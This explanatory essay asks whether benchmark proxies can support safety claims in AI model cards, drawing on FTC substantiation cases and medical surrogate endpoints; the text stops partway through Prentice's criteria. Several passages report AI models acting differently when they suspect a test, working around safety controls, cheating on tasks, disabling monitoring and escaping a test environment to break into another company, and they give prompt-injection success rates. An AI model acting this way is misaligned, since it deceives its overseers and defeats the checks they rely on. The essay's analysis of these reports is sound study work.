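# Whether proxy benchmark results can substantiate safety claims in AI model documentation

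## Safety statements in model cards and the tests behind them

A model card is a document that an AI developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, the tests the developer ran on it, its known limits and its safeguards. A system card does the same and also covers the product around the model, such as the standing instructions and filters that sit between the model and a user. Developers use the two names loosely. For example, xAI calls its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) a model card in the introduction.

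Model cards contain safety claims, which are statements that a model is safe, safer than another model, or below some level of risk. Developers base these claims largely on pre-release tests, which seldom measure harm itself. For example, a developer counts how many harmful requests the model refuses and uses that count to predict what will happen after release. Drug regulators and advertising authorities dealt with this kind of reasoning long before model cards existed.

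### What the documents contain

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues had fairly narrow programs in mind when they proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). Their two worked examples were a smile detector for photographs and a toxicity scorer for online comments. A card of a page or two would state what a program was for and give its error rates separately for different groups of people, because a good average can hide failures on, say, older faces. Testing a smile detector is close to using it, since in both cases it takes a photograph and returns a yes or no. Tests of general-purpose models lack this closeness because nobody can list in advance what people will ask of them, and this causes much of the difficulty with today's cards.

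At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Google publicly committed to disclosing its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. Fortune (2025) recalled this commitment after Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card. California and the European Union now also require some disclosure by law.

Model cards from 2026 vary enormously in length. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs past 200 pages, forty of which report general capability results. The rest cover catastrophic risks, hacking ability, the handling of harmful requests, the model's conduct as an agent (taking actions with tools as well as answering), its alignment, and its welfare. Anthropic ran most of the tests in-house. It also publishes separate risk reports. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that a system card comes out with each model and discusses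 that model, while a risk report comes out on its own schedule and assesses the overall danger posed by all the company's models together. The system card then only has to show whether the new model changes that assessment.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a web page that opens with seven headline points about safety, five of which compare the model with earlier ones. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and later in September it corrected its scores on a health test it had misconfigured. Because a card can change after publication, anyone who quotes one should note the date.

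Google DeepMind keeps its model cards brief. Its *Model cards*, a list whose latest entry dates from 5 November 2026, describes them as "simple, structured overviews". *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) says it covers the essentials on limitations, mitigations and safety performance. *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers the reader to the card for Gemini 3.6 Flash for more about limitations and acceptable use. The full results on severe risks are in separate safety reports, so a reader may need three documents to check one claim.

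Meta documented safety tests of its open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, in even less detail, at least in 2025. The Future of Life Institute noted in *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) that Meta reported expert-designed tests and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) without giving details. Fortune reported that safety experts criticised the model card for Meta's Llama 4, which was about as short as Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Missing detail matters more for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because users can run the model without the developer's filters and monitoring, and safety then depends mostly on how the model itself behaves.

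### Targets and what stands in for them

The target of a claim is the outcome or system the claim is about. For a used-car buyer, the target might be whether the car will start every morning through the winter. The buyer cannot observe that in advance, so they look up how reliable other cars of the same make and age have been. That record is a proxy, which is a measurement used as evidence about a target nobody has measured.

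"Surrogate measure" is a narrower term for a proxy outcome measured on the same subject in place of the outcome that matters. For example, a doctor who wants to prevent a stroke tracks the patient's blood pressure. The car buyer, by contrast, has data on the outcome that matters, but from the wrong cars.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare models. It works like a school exam in which every pupil gets the same paper and the same marking scheme.

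AI developers use both surrogate measures and evidence from different subjects, sometimes at once. In October 2026, on a web page that summarises its system cards, Anthropic (2026) described a benchmark of 300 harmful requests about elections, such as requests to spread false information about how to vote, and 300 legitimate ones. The benchmark uses the model's replies to test requests as a surrogate measure for damage to real elections. On the same page, Anthropic concludes that Claude Sonnet 5.5 stays below its higher danger thresholds because Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model on most tests, does. The evidence for that conclusion comes from a different model.

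### Four kinds of safety statement

Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* describes how developers compress internal test results into scorecards, threshold statements and short summaries, which they tie to their own policies. This compression makes different kinds of statements look alike. There are four kinds, and each requires more evidence than the one before.

The simplest safety statement in a model card reports a test result. Anthropic reports that Claude Haiku 5.5 "responded safely to every harmful request" on the election benchmark. To support this statement, a developer needs the requests, the responses and the rule for marking a response safe. Under some rules, a response can count as safe without being a refusal. OpenAI, for example, scores what it calls safe completion, which requires only that the response and actions stay within its policies. The result also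 applies only to the test that produced it. When Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5 as a coding agent, running 61 harmful requests ten times each, the model refused 84.3% of the time.

A comparison adds a second model. "GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol," OpenAI writes, where "aligned" means roughly that the model behaves as its developer intends. The company offers a new suite of tests, plus a simulation on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks in which Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. For a claim like this both models must face the same items under the same grader, and the gap must exceed what chance would produce. (Anthropic counts one wrongly refused legitimate request in 300, against none for the older model, as within the margin of error.)

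The choice of test items can also bias comparisons between models. OpenAI built its main benchmark of harmful conversations around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it drew its fixed set of attack prompts from attempts to break earlier models. It notes that earlier models are expected to score lower on those attacks. A new model would look better on such items even if it failed just as often overall, but on different inputs. The simulation on coding tasks seems less exposed to this problem, since OpenAI does not describe those tasks as picked for difficulty.

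Even a sound comparison between models does not establish the level of risk. *Section 4a*, hugobowne's notes on the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic calling the model "the best-aligned model that we have released to date" and also saying that it "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk". Both statements can be true because a more capable model can misbehave less often and still do more damage when it does.

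In a threshold judgement, a developer decides whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 5 "does not cross the CB-2 threshold". A model would cross that threshold if it could stand in for the scarce experts a team needs to develop new chemical or biological weapons.

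When two models are compared, a flaw in the test may affect both and partly cancel out. This doesn't happen when one model is judged against a threshold. The developer has to know which score corresponds to the threshold, and that a poor score reflects a weak model and not a poor attempt to bring out its abilities. One good demonstration can show that a model has an ability, as when OpenAI found that Astra had reached the company's Critical level for hacking, but no single failure shows that a model lacks one.

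In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November 2026 card, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the company that its newest model stays below CB-2, but complains that nobody has stated what higher number would have put it above. The complaint seems fair, because outsiders can hardly check the judgement without such a number. Developers often avoid the problem by comparing models. Haiku 5.5, for example, is judged not to meet CB-2 because it is weaker in this field than other models that do not meet it. This reasoning is reasonable, but it is only as reliable as the earlier judgement about the stronger models.

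The last type of safety statement is the overall verdict. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's June 2026 introduction of Claude Fable 5 as a model "we've made safe for general use". Anthropic's documents for specialists tend to be more guarded. In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, the company called the risk of catastrophes that the model's own actions might cause "very low but not negligible". That verdict did not cover deliberate misuse by people. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.2* states outright that making such a capable model generally available "comes with risks".

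A safety verdict has to consider what the model can do, how often it does it, whether the safeguards hold, who will use the product and how bad the worst outcome would be. Benchmarks measure only some of these things. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", even though Mythos 5.1 scored better than Mythos 5 on the company's automated audit of behaviour. Recent disclosures of incidents in which models had misbehaved during cybersecurity tests had made Anthropic less certain of its earlier view, so it could reasonably report both a better score and a higher risk.

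### An invented card entry

No developer published the following sentence, though each half of it resembles things that developers do publish:

> The model refused all 1,000 harmful test prompts and is safe for general use.

The first half is a result, and the second is an overall verdict that follows from it only if the reader accepts four steps in between.

1. The prompts represent the harm named. "General use" takes in every harm the product might do, including harms that begin with no harmful prompt at all. An attacker can hide instructions in a web page, for example, and so turn an agent against its own user. Haiku 5.5, which handled every harmful election request safely, gave way to hidden instructions in 24.4% of cases when it was operating a computer through the screen and the attacker had 15 attempts, Anthropic found.

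2. The count bounds the rate. Zero failures in 1,000 trials is compatible with a failure rate above zero. If the prompts were a random sample of the harmful requests to come, a model that fails on 3 in every 1,000 would still produce a clean sheet about one time in twenty. Rarer events slip through more easily. Monitoring of Mythos 5.1 inside Anthropic caught it working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of completions, and a test of 1,000 random completions would miss behaviour that rare at least nine times in ten. Nor are test prompts usually a random sample. OpenAI picks hard ones and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

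3. The tested model is the released one. Anthropic sells one underlying model as Fable, with stricter safeguards, and as Mythos, with looser ones, and it also tests a version that has none. In June 2026 Anthropic reported its alignment results for Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar, because the two share a model. Often the substitution is cautious, as when a developer tests without the filters that the product will have. It can also flatter. Safety instructions on Anthropic's own chat site improved the handling of harmful requests by Mythos 5.1, and a company that builds on the bare model does not get those instructions unless it writes its own.

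4. Behaviour in the test carries over to use. A model may recognise a test and act differently in it. Help Net Security, in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being under evaluation more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their conduct in the real world harder to predict.

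If all four steps hold, the developer has good reason to think that the released product will seldom comply with harmful requests of the kinds it tested. To call the product safe, someone must still decide what failure rate is acceptable, which depends on the harm. Three failures in a thousand might be tolerable if each one is an offensive joke, but hardly anyone would accept that rate for harmful advice to a suicidal teenager or help with a weapon.

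## What the law requires behind an efficacy or safety claim

In the United States, a company that makes an objective claim about its product must have evidence for the claim before making it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, developed this rule over half a century in cases about products such as sunburn remedies, painkilling creams and fruit juice. Lawyers call the evidence substantiation, and the FTC judges it against what the claim conveys to its readers. Many of these cases depended on a gap between what someone measured and what the company then claimed, and model cards have the same gap.

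The Federal Trade Commission first asks what claims an advertisement conveys, then whether those claims are false, misleading or unsubstantiated, and finally whether they matter to buyers. Judge Srinivasan described this method in *POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (2015), in which a federal appeals court reviewed the Commission's ruling against a pomegranate juice maker.

### What readers take from the words

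The FTC judges an advertisement by the overall impression it leaves on consumers acting reasonably. Under the Commission's opinion in *In the Matter of POM Wonderful LLC* (Ohlhausen, 2013), a reading is reasonable if at least a significant minority of reasonable consumers would share it. If an advertisement can reasonably be read in two ways and one is misleading, the seller is liable for the misleading reading. In its policy statement on substantiation, the FTC (1984) accepted that firms are unlikely to have evidence for claims they don't believe they are making, but it still expects them to recognize the reasonable readings of their own words and have evidence ready for those.

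POM Wonderful, the juice company, ran a magazine advertisement that showed an intravenous tube running through a bottle of its juice, under the headline "Life support". In the text, POM praised antioxidants and said they fight the free radicals "that can cause heart disease". POM did not write that the juice prevents heart disease, but the judge who first heard the case found that a significant minority of reasonable readers would understand the advertisement to mean that it does. The Commission and the appeals court agreed.

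Cautious adjectives did not help POM either. In a 2010 advertisement, POM called its studies "promising", "initial" and "preliminary" but also boasted of $34 million in medical research. The Commission decided that one or two such words do not change the overall impression, particularly when a word like "promising" describes the study favorably. A plain statement that the evidence was inconclusive might have changed it. Mentioning the research budget made matters worse because it suggested that the science was settled.

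The invented card entry quoted earlier, in which a model refused all 1,000 harmful test prompts "and is safe for general use", has the same structure. The count is accurate, and readers will naturally take it as the reason for the verdict. Calling the test results "encouraging" would change little. A 200-page system card may also have some of the effect of the $34 million, since readers who see that much testing may assume it settles the question.

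### Claims that tests prove it

How much evidence a company needs depends on whether it claimed to have proof. A company that states that its product works is making what the Commission calls an efficacy claim, and it needs a reasonable basis for that claim. If the company states that science has shown the product to work, it is making an establishment claim and needs whatever proof it said or implied it had.

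A developer who writes "our model rarely gives dangerous medical advice" has made something like an efficacy claim. If the developer adds "in a blinded review by 50 physicians", it must have conducted that review. Vaguer phrases such as "clinically proven" can require stronger evidence. For these, the Commission determines what evidence would convince the relevant scientific community and compares it with what the company has.

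Mentioning a study does not by itself make a sentence an establishment claim. As Srinivasan noted, POM went beyond describing its research in enough detail for consumers to judge it, and presented the results as convincing evidence that the juice worked. A developer who reports only the prompts, the scoring rule and the count therefore has a fairly strong argument that it has not made an establishment claim. But developers usually also draw a conclusion from the tests, so most safety verdicts in model cards would probably count as establishment claims if the Commission treated the cards as advertising at all.

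In the juice case, cardiologists and urologists told the Commission what kind of trial their fields require. It is harder to say what the relevant scientific community requires before someone may call a general-purpose model safe. A company might argue that it cannot have fallen short of a standard that is not settled. I think most regulators would reply, rightly, that a company should not suggest it has proof if it cannot say what would prove its claim.

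### Evidence in hand before speaking

The reasonable-basis rule comes from *Pfizer* (1972), a Federal Trade Commission case about a non-prescription product for minor burns and sunburn. BBB National Programs' *Pivotal Moments for Ad Law in the 70s* (2021) explains that a buyer should not have to enter "an economic gamble" to find out whether a product works as its maker says. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a law review note on the decision, quotes the Commission's warning that a claim without prior substantiation is unlawful whether or not it is true.

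Under the FTC policy, evidence that emerges after a company makes a claim does not excuse the company for making it too soon. The Commission may consider such evidence when deciding whether to bring a case, whether apparent flaws in the earlier evidence matter, and how broad an order to impose. So if a developer publishes a safety verdict in March and runs the supporting test in April, a good result does not excuse the early claim, though the Commission may well decide not to sue. Because developers revise their cards after publication, it makes sense for them to keep a dated record of what they knew when each version came out.

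What counts as a reasonable basis depends on six factors, usually called the Pfizer factors. Suppose a company advertises that its chatbot responds safely to people who mention suicide.

- The type of claim. This one concerns safety, and it is specific enough for a buyer to rely on it.
- The product. Anyone can use a chatbot, including teenagers, and an ordinary buyer has no good way to check how it behaves in a crisis.
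- The consequences of a false claim. Someone could die.
- The benefits of a truthful claim. A school or a parent could use the information to choose a safer product, so a standard that silences every company also does harm.
- The cost of developing the evidence. A benchmark of a few hundred written messages is cheap. Following real users for months is slow, expensive and intrusive.
- The amount of evidence that experts in the field consider reasonable. Clinicians would presumably want to know whether the written messages resemble what people in distress type, and whether a good reply leads to a good outcome.

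Under the FTC's Pfizer factors, the type of claim, the type of product and the consequences of a false claim all raise the standard of evidence for an AI safety claim. The benefits of a truthful claim and the cost of developing the evidence could lower it. The factors have no set weights, and the Commission decides case by case. In its POM Wonderful pomegranate juice case, it relied heavily on the sixth factor, how much evidence experts in the field consider reasonable.

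For health and safety claims, the Commission commonly asks for "competent and reliable scientific evidence". Ohlhausen quotes the usual definition: tests, research or other evidence from professionals in the relevant area, conducted and evaluated objectively by qualified people, using procedures generally accepted in the profession as accurate and reliable. The phrase does not specify a kind of study, but for POM's claims about disease, the experts persuaded the Commission that it meant randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who gets the product and who gets a substitute. The trials also had to measure something that predicts the disease, produce statistically significant results and, where possible, conceal from patients and researchers who was getting which.

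### Pomegranate juice and its stand-in measures

POM claimed that its products treat, prevent or reduce the risk of heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. Much of its evidence came from surrogate measures. The Commission's rule for these was strict. A marker can replace the disease in a study only if the link between the two is so close that a change in the marker is "confidently predictive" of a change in the disease. (Drug regulators have their own procedures for accepting such markers.)

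To support its heart disease claims, POM relied on the thickness of the artery walls in the neck, an indicator of plaque. In a small study, ten patients with narrowed arteries drank the juice every day for a year, and nine others did not. Thickness fell by up to 30% among the drinkers and rose by 9% in the comparison group. Two larger randomised trials, with 73 and 289 patients, later found no significant difference. POM knew this but still went on to run a $1 million campaign based on the first study, including its 30% figure. By then, the results on the stand-in measure no longer supported the claim, regardless of whether thinner artery walls would have meant fewer heart attacks.

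The prostate study had the opposite problem, a large effect on a doubtful measure. Researchers followed 46 men already treated for prostate cancer and tracked how quickly the level of a protein called PSA doubled in their blood. A slower rise suggests slower tumour growth. The doubling time lengthened from 15 months to 54, but the study had no control group, and its lead researcher noted that the rise in PSA often slows after surgery or radiation anyway. Experts on both sides testified that specialists do not accept PSA doubling time as a surrogate for the disease. The study also could not support a claim about preventing prostate cancer, because all the men already had it.

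Researchers testing the juice for erectile dysfunction gave 53 men the juice and a placebo drink in turn, and measured the effects with two questionnaires. The first was a single unvalidated question, on which 47% reported improvement with the juice and 32% with the placebo. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058; the usual threshold is 0.05). The second, a validated questionnaire with fifteen items, showed no sign of an effect (p = 0.72). POM's press release described both questionnaires but reported only the first one's results. An AI developer who ran two benchmarks for the same behaviour and published only the more favourable result would be doing much the same thing.

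The Commission held POM liable, with four of five commissioners finding 36 advertisements and promotional items misleading. It barred the company from making disease claims for any food, drug or supplement without at least two randomised trials. On appeal, the court upheld the finding of liability and the requirement of at least one trial. It struck down the blanket requirement of two because the Commission had not justified a rule that could keep true and useful information from consumers, for example when one large trial was nearly conclusive.

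How far this case applies to AI benchmarks is debatable. The studies had defects besides their measures, so the Commission never had to rule on a flawless trial with one unvalidated marker. Its stated rule leaves little doubt, though, that it would have rejected the disease claim in such a case. The court reviewed the Commission's findings deferentially and did not set a general test for surrogates.

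The court's response to POM's complaint that randomised trials are expensive applies more easily to AI. The judges said that POM needed the trials because of the claims it had chosen to make, and that it could instead make a weaker claim and clearly disclose the limits of its research. AI developers cannot directly test some of the harms they worry about most, so they will often lack the evidence for a strong claim, but they too can make a weaker one and disclose the limits of their tests.

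The case also bears on the personal liability of people who approve such documents. Matthew Tupper, POM's former president, argued that he should not be personally liable because one of the owners had the final say on advertisements. The court disagreed because he had helped to shape the advertisements and had the authority to decide which ones ran. The Commission did not have to show that he knew they were misleading, because it sought only an order against him, not money. In its *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, the FTC tells everyone directly involved in marketing to check the support for the claims.

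### An AI detector and a hallucination rate

Workado sold a tool that judges whether a person or an AI wrote a piece of text, and advertised it to marketers, students and other writers as 98.3% accurate. The FTC alleged in its August 2025 complaint, *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, that the company had neither built nor trained the underlying model. Students in Norway had made it for an undergraduate thesis and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado used the score for academic text to sell a detector for blog posts and marketing copy. It also promised, without testing, that the tool would catch text from other AI systems, such as Claude and GPT-4.

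The students had also tested their model on non-academic writing and posted the results. Its best overall accuracy there was 74.5%, but it recognised AI-written text only 53.2% of the time, which the Commission compared to a coin toss. Overall accuracy counts human and AI texts together, so a detector that rarely mistakes human writing for AI can score fairly well while missing nearly half of the AI texts. In an April 2025 press release, the FTC described the accuracy on general-purpose content as "just 53 percent", an error similar to the one it was prosecuting, though much smaller.

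Workado settled, so no court tested the allegations. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) sets out the terms, which the FTC later approved as final. To claim that a detection product works, the company must have competent and reliable evidence of sufficient quantity, quality and timeliness. It must keep that evidence and, within a day of making a claim, post a description of it on the product's web page. A model card could serve the same purpose as the posted description if it names the kind of text, user or task behind each number.

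Texas dealt with a different weakness in its case against Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts summaries of patients' records. Privacy World's *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm over False Claims* (2024) reports that Pieces advertised rates below 0.001% for "critical" and "severe" hallucinations (false statements that the software presents as fact). At least four major Texas hospitals used the product. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company had announced more than 5.4 million summaries.

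If the rate means errors per summary, it implies fewer than 54 severe errors in those 5.4 million summaries. To support a rate that low with a random sample, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors. The rate also depends on what counts as severe, who decides, and whether the company counts errors before or after a human has corrected the draft, none of which a reader of the advertisement could know.

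The attorney general said the figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its rate correctly. The 2024 settlement, which runs for five years and imposed no civil penalties, leaves that dispute open. Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company* reports that Pieces must explain clearly what its advertised metrics mean. Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI* notes that Pieces can instead have an outside auditor substantiate them. Disclosure costs much less than an audit, but it helps only hospitals that have someone able to judge the definition.

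### A fall detector with plenty of data

SafelyYou, which sells a camera system that detects falls in homes for elderly people, had much better evidence than Workado but still lost on some of its claims. The National Advertising Division, a self-regulatory body that reviews American advertising, opened the case on its own initiative and decided it in August 2026. Kilpatrick Townsend's *AI Claims Under the Microscope* (2026) describes the evidence as more than 143,000 falls across nearly 500 communities over five years, and peer-reviewed publications.

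The National Advertising Division accepted SafelyYou's claims that its system alerts staff within seconds and gives one false alarm per sensor every two years. It also accepted the claim that the system detects falls "with over 99% accuracy", but asked the company to disclose that the figure came from a single study, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain SafelyYou Safety AI Claims Supported* (2026). It rejected the claim of "industry-leading capabilities and reliability" because no reliable comparative evidence supported it.

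They also objected to the slogan "Proven to reduce falls, risk, and costs while elevating care". Homes that used the system had better outcomes, but Kelley Drye's *NAD Reminds AI Advertisers* explains that caregivers had used its information to change how they looked after residents, and that the studies did not separate the software's contribution from the caregivers'. SafelyYou's own report had said that "no causal attribution" was possible.

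One part of the decision is hard to reconcile with the rest. The reviewers let the company say that its system is "proven to reduce falls by 40%" and fall-related emergency visits by 80% "in the senior living communities we serve". That claim also contains the word "proven", and saying that a system reduces falls still means that it causes the reduction. Kilpatrick Townsend attributes the reviewers' decision to the company having limited the claim to communities using the product. That limit addresses where the result applies, but not really what caused it.

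Developers of general-purpose models have the same difficulty telling why harm is rare after release. The model may be behaving well, the filters may be stopping most bad requests, or few users may have tried anything harmful. This uncertainty can weaken a claim about the model more than a claim about the whole product.

SafelyYou agreed to comply. Compliance with a self-regulatory body's decisions is voluntary, and the Commission does not have to follow them, so the body's approval will not automatically protect an advertiser.

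### Whether a model card is a commercial claim

None of these cases concerned a model card, so applying them to AI developers is an inference. It rests first on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive acts or practices (FTC, 1983) and isn't confined to paid advertisements. The Commission's substantiation policy covers objective claims about an advertised product "however conveyed", and in the juice case it acted against press releases, newsletters and web pages. A model card published on the day of a product's launch, with the safety results highlighted at the top, is quite similar to these.

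However, a developer could argue that the card is closer to a scientific report than to an advertisement, and that constitutional free speech protection should therefore cover it more fully. Developers write these documents partly for researchers and regulators, report failures that advertisements would usually leave out, and publish some of the information because the law requires it. The Commission would also have to show that the statement mattered to buyers, which may be difficult for a sentence deep in a long document.

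Ohlhausen cites the principle that the Commission considers how a claim's intended audience would understand it. An engineer choosing a model for a bank will probably know that a benchmark refusal rate does not measure how often the model causes harm, but a parent probably will not. The same sentence could therefore be acceptable in a technical appendix and misleading on a product page.

Workado's case suggests that the Commission is more likely to act against advertising than against technical documentation. The students in Norway had published something close to a model card, with the bad results next to the good one, and the Commission brought no case against them in that complaint. It brought the case against Workado, which had used the best number in its advertising. By the same logic, Anthropic's launch-day remark that it had made Claude Fable 5 "safe for general use" is probably the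 most legally exposed statement described so far, more so than anything in the long document behind it. But if a developer draws its marketing from a model card, the Commission has good reason to examine the card too.

### The FTC's 2026 proposal on accuracy

On 1 July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy on what AI companies implicitly promise. Its *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) argues that a company may deceive consumers if it steers a model's output against their reasonable expectations, even to comply with a state law. The companies themselves create these expectations. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026), the FTC quotes their marketing as evidence that they have promised the most reliable answer that technology and resources allow.

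Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* reports that, under the proposal, hallucinations caused by the limits of the technology generally do not raise the same concern. A company can also reduce its risk by telling users what it is doing, but fine print is not enough, because the disclosure must be prominent enough to change what users expect.

In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to address state laws that require changes to truthful AI output. In its draft policy statement, the FTC (2026) singled out Colorado's AI law, which it says federal law overrides where the two conflict. The public could comment on the draft until 31 July. Even a final version would have limited force, because a policy statement is normally the least binding form of guidance an agency can give, as the law firm BCLP points out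 in *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026).

The proposal does not address safety benchmarks, but its reasoning could apply to them because it treats years of general marketing as a promise about how a model will behave. If "reliable" in a slogan can carry an implied claim, so can "safe". The proposal is also in some tension with safety work, in which developers deliberately keep models from giving certain correct answers, for instance about weapons. When a model openly refuses, the user knows that it is withholding an answer. A developer whose model secretly gave a worse answer would face more risk under this policy, whatever the developer's motive.

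### State laws on safety statements

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It prohibits them from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. These large developers face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek.

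The law is narrower than the FTC's doctrine in two ways. First, it defines catastrophic risk as, roughly, the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, through means such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. A misleading claim about how a chatbot treats a suicidal teenager would normally not be covered. Second, the law exempts statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances, whereas the FTC can act against a company that sincerely believed its own advertisement.

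"Reasonable under the circumstances" resembles the Pfizer test, and a court might well ask similar questions, such as what the developer had tested and what it knew about the limits of those tests. But the law doesn't expressly require a developer to have evidence before making a statement. The law covers threshold judgements, such as Anthropic's finding that a model does not cross its threshold for biological weapons. A developer that made such a judgement carefully using imperfect proxies, and said they were imperfect, would have a good argument for the exception.

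New York's RAISE Act also forbids the largest developers from making false or misleading safety statements. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it closer to California's law. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

### The suits against OpenAI

State attorneys general are already suing OpenAI, before these laws have matured. Florida sued in June 2026. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that by November at least eight states had suits against the company over ChatGPT. These states say that the chatbot harms children and deceives adults, including by giving dangerous medical advice and encouraging paranoia. OpenAI replied in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving it.

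California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed a different kind of case against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, after the company's agents escaped from a test environment in July and broke into the AI company Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office says OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

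Bonta makes two claims, one under the state's general law against unfair competition and one for public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a considerable number of people. The first covers statements that IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes as being about the safety of OpenAI's model development and testing. In the complaint, Bonta calls the company's promises about safety and security deceptive, citing models that "cheat on tasks" and try to deceive the systems monitoring them. He adds that OpenAI reported agents that had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, and that it reported to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure is not a count of cyberattacks.

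OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit seems to single out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said that since the break-in, OpenAI has published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked with the attorney general's office. The fact that other companies have the same problem may affect how blameworthy OpenAI was, but it is a weaker answer to the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told people and what it knew at the time.

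The dispute is less about proxies than the juice and detector cases were. A developer can only estimate how a model will behave among millions of users, but it can check directly whether its test environment is isolated and its monitoring is switched on. It therefore has much less excuse for relying on indirect evidence when it makes claims about isolation or monitoring.

California wants a court order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and $2,500 from each defendant for every violation it proves. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

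## When a surrogate measure can stand in for the outcome

In the pomegranate juice case, the Federal Trade Commission would accept a marker in place of a disease only if changes in the marker reliably predicted changes in the disease. Medical statisticians first proposed a formal way to establish this in 1989. That same year, doctors running a heart trial found that a sensible-looking surrogate can fail badly.

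### The heart-rhythm trial

After a heart attack, many people have extra beats that start in the lower chambers of the heart, and these people are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, so it seemed reasonable to expect the drugs to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this with encainide, flecainide and moricizine.

The patients had at least six extra beats an hour and few or no symptoms. The investigators first tried the drugs on them and checked the effect with a portable heart monitor. The drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of 2,309 patients (*Preliminary report*, 1989). The investigators then randomly assigned those 1,727 to a drug or a placebo. This favored the drugs, because it left out the patients in whom the surrogate had not responded.

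After ten months on average, 56 of the 730 patients taking encainide or flecainide had died, against 22 of the 725 taking a placebo. The drugs did worst on the outcome they were meant to prevent, with 33 patients on the drugs dying of a disturbed heart rhythm or surviving a cardiac arrest, against 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final Report CAST Study* gives a final count of 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, about one additional death for every 21 people treated. Moricizine, which stayed in the trial longer, did no better.

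The explanation for why the drugs killed people is still partly conjecture. Lane and Tinker (2017), in *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages*, report the suggestion that the drugs slowed electrical signals in the heart, which makes it easier for a signal to circle back and set off a dangerous rhythm. A poor blood supply to the heart muscle may have made this worse. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* supports that idea by reporting that the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in one type of heart attack and by only 1.7 in the other. On either account, the drugs removed the extra beats but also affected the heart in a way that counting beats could not detect.

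### Prentice's criteria

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice formally defined a measure as a valid surrogate if testing whether a treatment changes the measure is also a valid way to test whether the treatment changes the outcome (reviewed in Weir and Taylor, 2022, *Informed decision‐making*). *Short-Term Relapse Quantitation as a Fully Surrogate Endpoint for Long-Term Sustained Progression*, a study of a multiple sclerosis drug, turns this definition into four conditions. In these conditions, Z is the treatment a patient receives, S is the surrogate, T is the true outcome, and P(T | S) is the probability of the outcome given the surrogate.

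1. The treatment changes the outcome: P(T | Z) ≠ P(T).
2. The treatment changes the surrogate: P(S | Z) ≠ P(S).
3. The surrogate and the outcome are related: P(T | S) ≠ P(T).
4. Once the surrogate is known, the treatment adds no information about the outcome: P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

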